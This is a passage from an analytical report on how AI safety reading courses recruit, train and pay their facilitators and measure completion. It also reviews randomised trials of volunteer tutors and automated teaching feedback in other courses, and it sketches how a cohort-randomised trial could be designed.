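Even so, only about 60 of the 130, or between four and five per group, were still attending when the organisers wrote their post near the end of term. The dropout rate was significantly higher at MIT, where the course had started later, had no office to meet in and had attracted fewer groups of friends. Many participants left before the seventh and eighth weeks, which covered the technical work that those who stayed often liked best. A reader of the post suggested that ten people per group was too many. The organisers' two governance groups lost only one of their 15 participants, though the same reader guessed that those participants had already been committed to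 the subject.

### Eighteen volunteers in Cape Town

AI Safety Cape Town ran its first course with 18 volunteer facilitators, and 76 participants completed it. Afterwards, Hyams asked donors on the funding site Manifund for $220 per volunteer, or $3,960 in total, but the request (*Paying our teaching assistants for an AISF course*) raised nothing.

The $220 would have been a thank-you rather than a wage, since it would come to $5.50 an hour if each volunteer worked five hours a week for eight weeks. The course was already over, so the money could not have improved it, but it might have persuaded some of the 18 to come back. A group that keeps its facilitators has fewer people to train for the next course and more who have experience.

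Hyams says the feedback on the facilitators was great but gives no ratings. The request also omits how many people started the course, so the 76 could be nearly all of them or fewer than half.

### AI Safety Collab

In AI Safety Collab, organisers from many local groups advertise the course and look for facilitators, while a central team handles applications, scheduling and training. For spring 2025, AI Safety Collab asked each group to provide enough facilitators for its own members and, if possible, extra facilitators for groups that had too few. By that summer, ENAIS had made providing facilitators optional.

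*Your group needs all the help it can get* (gergo, 2025) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that local organisers spend too much time on administration. Someone who can't spare ten hours a week to run a group could still lead one or two cohorts if another team did the rest. Its author runs an organisation that helps such groups with marketing. Chris Leong, who had organised courses in Australia and New Zealand, agreed that far more people would volunteer to facilitate than to handle logistics. BlueDot Impact had usually been short of facilitators, but a small group may run out of organisers first.

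Jones was more doubtful, because BlueDot Impact had tried supporting a few local groups and found that involving a third party could create more work than it saved, especially on small courses. Each group wanted something different, such as its own facilitators, a translation or in-person meetings. When a facilitator fell ill, the staff had to find a substitute and consult the group. gergo replied that most groups would accept a standard course in return for the help. AI Safety Collab's growth suggests that many would, though groups that insist on their own version presumably don't join.

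AIS Collab Germany has published figures for two earlier rounds. It calls its facilitators moderators and counts anyone who attended at least one session as active.

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Active participants | 63 | 60 |
| Moderators | 16 | 9 |
| Groups | 12–14 | 9 |
| Attendance at the start | About 90% | About 78% |
| Attendance at the end | About 40% | About 48% |
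| Completed the course | 30 | 38 |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |

If the attendance percentages refer to active participants, about 25 people came to the final sessions in winter (roughly two per group) and about 29 in summer (roughly three per group).

The largest drop in participation came before the first meeting. In winter, 55 of the 118 applicants never attended, although the organisers list nearly all of them as confirmed. BlueDot Impact had people confirm by marking their free hours, and 93% of those who confirmed attended the first meeting in March 2024. The German organisers likewise recommended collecting availability in advance and forming groups around shared times.

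Survey respondents rated their moderators about 4.3 out of 5 on average in winter and 4.1 in summer, but only about 18 people answered the winter survey and eight the summer one. The organisers also report that about 25% of the summer participants, or two of the eight who answered, would not have taken part in anything on AI safety without the course.

The organisers estimate that each successful participant took nine to ten hours of organisational work. For the summer round, that makes a total of 342 to 380 hours, or about six per active participant. They don't say in the summary whether the estimate includes the moderators' time. If it does, sessions probably took up much of the total, since nine moderators working four hours a week for eight weeks would account for 288 hours.

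In spring 2025, AI Safety Collab had 236 participants, nearly four times as many as in the German summer round. The organisers reported that the share of accepted applicants who became active had risen from 73% to 76%. However, they now counted everyone assigned to a group as active, whether or not they had attended, so the true share may have fallen.

### A paid course with an hour of training

The Center for AI Safety pays its facilitators. Its AI Safety, Ethics and Society course offered $1,500 for a first group in November 2025, or just under $25 an hour for about five hours a week over 12 weeks plus an hour of training.

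Some facilitators receive only part of the stipend, or none of it. Under the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Stipend Terms and Conditions*, people living in China, India, Russia and several other countries can take part only as unpaid volunteers. Unless a treaty exempts them, recipients elsewhere outside the United States lose 30% to US tax, which reduces a $1,500 stipend to $1,050.

Applicants to facilitate the Center for AI Safety's course need significant previous involvement in AI safety, but teaching experience is optional. The application form and the interview each take half an hour. Training lasts one hour, which is no longer than the 2021 workshop in Cambridge and much shorter than BlueDot Impact's two weeks in 2024. Most of the support comes later, through weekly check-ins, a Slack channel and calls with the course manager. Cambridge's facilitators had usually ignored their attendance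 forms, but the Center pays its facilitators at the end of the course, which gives them a reason to send in their weekly reports.

In 2022 the organisation ran a full-time summer programme in machine learning for just over 100 students, mostly undergraduates. It had too few teaching assistants to put one in each discussion group, so the assistants sent students into breakout rooms and moved between them. Woodside writes in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that some students found nobody to talk to because the others had switched off their cameras. Woodside, who had written the matching algorithm for Cambridge the year before, decided to hold future discussions only with a designated facilitator. That autumn, the Center for AI Safety offered facilitators about $30 an hour in *Announcing an Empirical AI Safety Program*.

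### What counts as completing a course

AI Safety Collab's advertised 63% completion rate matches the German summer round, where 38 of 60 active participants completed the course. That rate excludes people who never came. The organisers had accepted 82 people, and 46% of them finished, the same share as were still attending at Harvard and MIT. In the winter round, 48% of active participants completed the course.

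The organisers do not define "successful" completion in the German report. It clearly did not require a project, since the 38 people who completed the summer round submitted only two between them. *AI Safety Courses*, a list by the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) of courses that use its textbook, gives common requirements for a certificate, including attending at least 80% of sessions (seven out of eight) and submitting a final project or equivalent. Very few of the 38 could have met these requirements.

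In Woodside's programme, 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out, a completion rate of 61%. This is close to the 63% figure, but Woodside's students had to pass all but two of their assignments, and nearly half of the graduates reported spending more than 30 hours a week on the course. Students also received stipends of up to $4,500, and most graduates said they would not have taken part without one.

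A comparison per facilitator avoids some of these problems, though not the differing definitions. The first row assumes one facilitator per group.

| Course | Started, per facilitator | Finished, per facilitator | What the second figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, 2022 | 10 | 4.6 | Still attending near the end |
| Cape Town | Not given | 4.2 | Completed, undefined |
| Germany, winter 2023 | 3.9 | 1.9 | Completed, undefined |
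| Germany, summer 2024 | 6.7 | 4.2 | Completed, undefined |

Three of the four courses ended with four or five people per facilitator. The German winter round had more moderators than groups, so some moderators must have shared a group. The Center for AI Safety has no row because it published only an enrolment figure for 2024, which was 240 participants (*AISN #45*, 2024).

AI Safety Collab's later figures are also hard to interpret. Its notice for winter 2026 gives a completion rate of 54% and a satisfaction score of 9.5 out of 10, compared with 63% and 8.9 in earlier notices. Satisfaction among people who answer the survey can rise even as more of the other participants drop out. The earlier score may also not have measured satisfaction with the course. In the German winter round, participants rated the feeling of community 8.9 out of 10 and their likelihood of recommending the course 7.8.

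### What groups can take from BlueDot Impact

A local group can share and adapt BlueDot Impact's reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking, instead of writing its own course. BlueDot Impact also publishes the session plans and exercises from its facilitator training, and almost all of its software is on GitHub. Groups must credit BlueDot Impact, and the material is provided as is. Other people own most of the articles on the reading lists, so a group may need the owner's permission to translate one.

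A student society can advertise a course "based on" BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy curriculum, but it can't call it the BlueDot AGI Strategy course or claim to be collaborating with BlueDot Impact without an agreement. The same rule applies to certificates, which a group can issue only for its own course. CeSIA, by contrast, offers groups certificates that carry its name and the name of its textbook.

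Groups also have to run the software on their own servers and fix it themselves, although their members can use BlueDot Impact's website to track their reading. This hardly matters for a single cohort, and Jones thought a student group could manage with a shared document and a few online forms.

The training materials are harder to use without help. BlueDot Impact will not train a group's facilitators, so someone in the group has to host the practice discussions and give feedback, and a first-time organiser may never have seen a good session. A group that joins AI Safety Collab gets training from the central team but has less say over the course.

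### The case for and against volunteers

Volunteers save these groups a lot of money relative to their budgets. At the Center for AI Safety's rate for a first group, paying the nine moderators in Germany would have cost $13,500, or about $355 for each person who completed the course. Paying the 18 in Cape Town would have cost $27,000, and that group could not raise even $3,960. Without volunteers, most of these courses would realistically have been smaller or had groups with no facilitator. Woodside's experience suggests that an inexperienced facilitator is better than none.

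Unlike a paid stranger on Zoom, local volunteers can also recruit through friends and university departments, meet participants in person and stay in touch after the course. AI Safety Collab asks local organisers to talk individually with engaged participants when the course ends. The organisers at Harvard thought their office had led to many more conversations between newcomers and experienced members. MIT's higher losses are consistent with that, though its course differed in other ways too.

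Volunteers also learn the subject by leading a group. AI Safety Collab planned its 2025 course around "peer facilitation", which lets people who would not meet BlueDot Impact's current requirements learn this way. But a facilitator who is still learning can correct fewer mistakes than an expert, and participants may not notice the ones that are missed. The Harvard and MIT groups used expert facilitators, so their own members lost most of the training they would have gained from leading discussions.

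Attendance fell in these courses, but it is unclear whether volunteers were the cause. BlueDot Impact, which paid its facilitators, still had 71% of participants at the last discussion in March 2024, compared with 40% and 48% in Germany. However, BlueDot Impact had also chosen its participants from a larger pool, while the German organisers accepted 82 of 83 applicants in summer 2024. Harvard and MIT lost more than half of their participants despite having some of the best-qualified facilitators of any of these courses.

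An organiser who pays facilitators can more easily require two weeks of training, written reports and comments on exercises, and can withhold money from someone who stops turning up. A volunteer who finds the paperwork tedious can leave, and a small group may have nobody to take over. The German organisers asked for better support for moderators, including meetings halfway through the course to exchange advice. These meetings would cost very little and would come early enough for a moderator whose group had dwindled to two people to merge it with another.

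## Randomised trials in other courses taught by volunteers or tutors

No AI safety course appears to have published a trial comparing volunteers with paid facilitators, or trained facilitators with untrained ones. BlueDot Impact randomised staff comments on project proposals in 2024, but did not vary the discussions. The closest trials come from a free programming course, online mathematics tutoring and the British civil service.

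### Code in Place

Stanford University started Code in Place in spring 2020 as a free online version of the first half of its introductory programming course. Students watch recorded lectures, write programs and meet once a week in a section of about ten, led by a volunteer. In his slides *Scaling Introductory Programming Courses*, co-founder Sahami (2021) reports that within seven days more than 1,000 people applied to lead sections. Of these, 908 taught 10,428 students.

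Applicants gave advice on debugging a program and recorded a five-minute video of themselves teaching. Those accepted had two and a half hours of live training, mostly in groups of 20 run like the sections they would lead. One hour of it came after their first section, when they could discuss their own teaching. BlueDot Impact's facilitators in 2024 had much longer training, but all of it came before the course.

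Code in Place now turns away volunteers because it has more than it needs for its number of students, according to Stanford Digital Education's *Foothill College and Stanford create online class on computer coding*. AI safety courses have usually had too few facilitators, probably because far more people can help a beginner with a short program than can answer questions about AI safety research. Code in Place also welcomes people who have only recently learned the material, whereas BlueDot Impact now wants facilitators with experience in the field.

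In 2020, 56% of students submitted all the assignments, and the course has since reported a completion rate of 65%. Usually fewer than 10% of students finish open online courses without sections. The sections may explain much of that gap, but the admissions process may too. About 50,000 people started an application in 2020, 20,000 finished it and 10,000 got a place, so most of the people likely to give up early had already done so before the course began.

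In the 2021 course studied in *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023), students completed an average of 34% of the third and last assignment, which was optional. Recorded attendance averaged about 38% of sections, but this may exclude sections held on another video platform.

### Feedback on how volunteers respond to students

Demszky and colleagues used the 2021 course to test whether software could help volunteers teach better. They measured "uptake", which is how much a teacher builds on what a student has just said. If a student says "I added 30 to 70", the reply "Where did the 70 come from?" shows a lot of uptake, while "Okay" shows almost none because it could follow nearly anything.

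The software transcribed each recorded section and estimated the probability that the instructor was replying to a particular student's remark. It counted a reply as uptake if this probability was above 0.8, and ignored student remarks of fewer than five words. A few days later, the instructor could open a private page showing their number of uptakes, examples from their transcript, their share of the talking and advice. Transcription cost about $1 per hour of audio.

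All 1,136 instructors could find their feedback page on the course website, but a random half also received a weekly email with a link to it. The analysis covered 918 instructors and 10,794 students, leaving out sections that the software could not record or that were not in English. The email raised the share of instructors who had opened their feedback from about 18% to 71%.

| Measure | Without the email | Effect of the email | Effect of opening the feedback |
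|---|---|---|---|
| Uptakes per hour | 8.6 | +0.60 (7%) | +1.13 (13%) |
| Questions per hour | 27.8 | +1.70 (6%) | +3.17 (11%) |
| Repetitions of students' words per hour | 31.9 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Instructor's share of the talking | 80% | No clear change | No clear change |

The last column adjusts for the fact that the email changed the behaviour of only some instructors. After allowing for differences between instructors, it persuaded about 54% of them to open feedback they would otherwise have ignored:

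0.60 extra uptakes ÷ 0.536 = about 1.1 extra uptakes per hour

This calculation assumes that the email affected teaching only by getting people to open the page. That seems reasonable, since the message was two generic sentences and a link.

The evidence that students benefited is much weaker. Opening the feedback raised completion of the second assignment by an estimated 3.5 percentage points, but this was not significant at the usual 5% level. There was no clear effect on completion of the third assignment or on attendance. More students answered the final survey, but their ratings of the course did not change. Only 16% of students responded, and nearly all of them gave it at least 8 out of 10.

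An AI safety course could use the same measure, because software can count follow-up questions without being given the right answers. But a high count would not prove that a discussion was good. A facilitator might take up only the ideas they agree with, or reply to every remark when it would be better to let another participant answer. A transcript of the main call would also miss work in pairs, which BlueDot Impact's session plans rely on heavily, whereas Code in Place instructors spent about 1% of their time in breakout rooms.

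### What later trials found

*Does Increased Choice over Learning Topic Improve the Effectiveness of Automated Feedback* (2025) describes a 2023 trial that tested whether 583 Code in Place instructors would do better if they chose the topic of the feedback they received. Half could choose between topics such as drawing out ideas and connecting one student's idea to another's. The researchers assigned topics to the other half in the same proportions.

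Having a choice did not clearly change how instructors taught or whether they read the feedback. Students attended 3.58 sessions on average when their instructors had no choice, and 0.11 more (3%) when they did. The researchers had not expected this increase and could not explain it by anything they measured in the teaching. They tested eight main outcomes, which would give a 34% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level if the outcomes were independent (1 − 0.95⁸). The attendance result therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

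Code in Place also offered a random group of students access to GPT-4, then one of the most capable chatbots. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) reports that the offer reduced engagement with the course, but that students who took it up did better in the exam. An AI safety course has even more reason to watch for lower engagement, because a participant who stops attending makes the discussion group smaller for everyone else.

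Members of the Code in Place team also built a tool that matched volunteers who had 20 spare minutes with students who were working on an assignment at that moment. They tried it in a six-week programming course with 9,000 students and 600 volunteers. Malik, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *TeachNow* that one such session raised retention by almost 15%. They randomised which students could receive an offer of help, but then compared those who accepted with similar students who had received no offer. Only about a third of the students offered help took it, and they may have been keener to begin with. A similar tool might still help AI safety participants who get stuck on a technical reading between sessions.

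The trial with the setting most like an AI safety cohort took place on Schoolhouse.world, where volunteers, mostly high school students, teach mathematics for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each tutor leads eight 75-minute Zoom sessions with the same group of up to ten learners. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) randomised 1,030 tutors over two courses in spring 2024. A third received no feedback, a third received automated feedback on their own teaching, and a third received the same feedback while their learners saw how much the group had talked.

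Tutors who received feedback asked for learners' ideas 8% more often and built on them 9% more often. Their learners explained their reasoning 15% more often, from a low base of 1.6 times an hour. Attendance, practice test scores and ratings did not change. Tutors' share of the talking also stayed the same, at more than 90%, and telling learners about this made no difference.

Interviews with 17 of the tutors help explain why. Several had followed a suggestion to ask "what questions do you have?" instead of "any questions?", but they could not make learners answer. Ten of the 17 said getting learners to engage was the hardest part of tutoring. AI safety participants have usually applied for a discussion course, so they are probably more willing to talk than teenagers preparing for a test. But some cohorts in BlueDot Impact's 2024 course were hesitant too, and better questions alone may not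 be enough to get them talking.

Automated feedback has also worked outside online courses. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 224 mathematics and science teachers in Utah. The feedback led teachers to ask 20% more questions that probed pupils' own thinking, but other features of their teaching stayed the same. Across these trials, feedback has changed specific habits by roughly 5 to 20%, but nobody has clearly shown that learners know more as a result.

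### AI suggestions during a session

Tutors in those trials got feedback after the session, too late to help with a question they had handled badly. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tool that advised tutors while they worked. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor could press a button, see three suggested replies, and edit one or ask for others. The researchers had based the suggestions on how experienced teachers described their own thinking.

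The trial covered 783 paid tutors and 1,013 pupils aged roughly 8 to 12, who met one-to-one by text chat. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions when their tutors had the tool, compared with 62% when they did not. Among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% with the tool and 56% without it. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

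Wang and colleagues originally planned to judge the tool by year-end mathematics scores, which did not improve significantly. Most pupils had switched between tutors with and without the tool over less than two months, so a benefit was unlikely to show up in those scores. Pupils' ratings of their tutors did not change.

FEV Tutor, the company that employed the tutors, has since gone bankrupt, according to an email published as *Jonathan Bechtel on AI tutoring (from my email)* (Bechtel, 2025). *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British schools in which an AI model wrote to pupils directly, supervised by human tutors. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic after help from the model, and 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. The trial was small and exploratory, but tutors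 praised the model's Socratic questions, and current models are much stronger.

Parts of an AI safety course resemble these mathematics lessons. For example, an explanation of reinforcement learning from human feedback can be wrong, and a live tool could help a facilitator spot the missing step. Other questions, such as whether governments should license AI developers, have no correct answer for a tool to steer people towards. It could still suggest an objection nobody has raised, but its choice of objections could tilt the discussion. Text chat also gives a tutor time to read three suggestions, while a facilitator on a call with eight people would have to read them while listening.

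### Training people to teach

The UK government's Evaluation Academy trains civil servants to teach their colleagues how to evaluate policies. In May 2025 its organisers randomly gave 63 people a place on the July course and put 55 on a waiting list for November. The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy 2025* (2025) describes five days of training over two weeks. Participants studied several modules with experts, who coached them on how to teach the material. In the second week, the participants taught it to one another.

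Compared with people on the waiting list, they became about one point more confident in delivering training, on a five-point scale, and could name about eight more people in government they would feel comfortable asking for advice. They did slightly better on a test of evaluation methods, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because they already knew the subject well.

The trial measured confidence with two questions that participants answered about themselves, and did not measure how well anyone taught. The training group answered the questions in the final session, when enthusiasm was likely to be highest. The evaluation left out the later stage in which participants trained their own colleagues, because departments organised it in different ways.

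Even so, having a waiting list as a comparison group makes this stronger evidence than Saeri and Noetel's 2023 evaluation, which found a half-point rise in confidence but had no comparison group. Of the 118 people in the trial, 114 answered the final survey, so missing answers can't explain the result. An AI safety course could copy the design by training half its new facilitators before one round and the other half before the next. It would then need to ask participants about the sessions, or have someone watch recordings without knowing which facilitators had been trained.

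### Does a smaller group help?

None of these trials compared groups of different sizes, so they don't show whether a cohort should have five people or eight. They do suggest that keeping a group small is not enough to produce a discussion. On Schoolhouse.world, about four learners came to an average session, and the tutor still did 91.5% of the talking. Even if someone had been talking for all 75 minutes, the learners would have shared about six minutes, or a minute and a half each. BlueDot Impact's 2024 plan gave each person about 12 minutes to speak in pair work alone, whatever the size of the cohort.

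Group size may also affect which kinds of help work. In an earlier trial of one-to-one tutoring that Demszky and colleagues cite, a live display of who was talking raised students' share of the talk by 13–14%. On Schoolhouse.world, learners saw a figure for the whole group after the session, and it had no effect. One learner said that even when he talked more, the number barely changed. The comparison is only suggestive because the timing of the feedback also differed.

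An AI safety course could directly test the effect of cohort size by randomly assigning people to cohorts of five or eight with the same session plan. Cohorts of five require facilitators to run 60% more sessions, so they would have to be noticeably better to justify the extra work. The analysis should compare everyone by the cohort size they were assigned, including people who drop out, because dropouts can turn a cohort of eight into a cohort of five.

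### A trial an AI safety course could run

BlueDot Impact was able to randomise individuals in its project test because staff commented on each proposal separately. Everyone in a discussion cohort has the same facilitator and hears the same conversation, so organisers of a discussion trial have to assign whole cohorts to one version or the other. They could pair cohorts with similar experience and meeting times, then toss a coin to decide which cohort in each pair gets which version.

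This makes the trial much larger, because eight people in one cohort provide less information than eight people in eight different cohorts. If a facilitator is excellent, all eight may give high ratings for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of people needed by:

1 + (cohort size − 1) × r

Here r is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from differences between cohorts. If cohorts differ only by chance, r is 0 and the trial needs no extra people. If everyone in a cohort always gives the same answer, r is 1 and a cohort of eight counts as one person.

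The table shows how many cohorts of eight a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given improvement in participants' ratings of the discussions. Half the cohorts would get each version, and the significance level is 5%. In 2021 the ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points out of ten. No AI safety course seems to have published a value for r, so the table uses two plausible ones.

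| Improvement in average rating | People needed if all were independent | Cohorts needed if r = 0.1 | Cohorts needed if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 800 | 170 | 240 |
| 0.6 points | 356 | 76 | 108 |
| 1 point | 128 | 28 | 40 |

With r at 0.2, doubling the cohort size to 16 would only reduce the number of cohorts needed from 240 to 200. Missing answers would have a larger effect. If half the participants didn't answer the survey, as in 2021, the number needed in the first row would rise from 170 to 260, and the people who did answer might not be typical.

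BlueDot Impact trained roughly 360 to 550 people a month in 2026, enough for about 45 to 69 cohorts of eight, so it could run a trial with 170 cohorts in about three or four months. A trial of facilitator training would take longer. Facilitators can't forget a technique before their next group, so all of a facilitator's cohorts would have to be in the same half of the trial, as on Schoolhouse.world. If each facilitator led three cohorts and r stayed at 0.1 across all 24 participants, the trial would need 110 facilitators to detect an improvement of 0.4 points, and BlueDot Impact has a little over 40.

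Testing a session plan is easier because the same facilitator can use one version with a Tuesday cohort and another with a Wednesday cohort. This removes much of the variation between facilitators, so the trial would need fewer cohorts. The facilitator might prefer one version and put more effort into it, which is a reason to have someone else mark the results.

Switching between cohorts would make the versions harder to compare. On Schoolhouse.world, at most 1.5% of learners attended sessions in more than one condition, but BlueDot Impact's participants made more than a thousand switching requests in one round in 2024. The organisers could let people switch only to cohorts using the same version. In a round of 30 cohorts, that would cut the chance of finding a suitable alternative from 95% to about 77%, on the earlier assumption that each cohort has a one in ten chance of suiting someone.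 They could also allow any switch and analyse everyone according to their original cohort, which would make any real effect look smaller.

Participants' ratings would be a poor main outcome, since people can enjoy a discussion without learning much. Attendance at the last session is better, because the organisers have this data for every participant. For technical topics, participants could write an explanation a month after the course, and markers who don't know which cohort each participant was in could check it against a list of the steps it should include.

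Contested questions need a different test. Participants could write the strongest case for and against a claim such as "governments should license the developers of the most powerful AI systems". Markers could score both cases for accuracy and for whether they answer the main objections. The score should not depend on which side the participant takes, because otherwise the most persuasive facilitator would get the best result. Two people should mark each answer, since reasonable markers will sometimes disagree about which argument is strongest.
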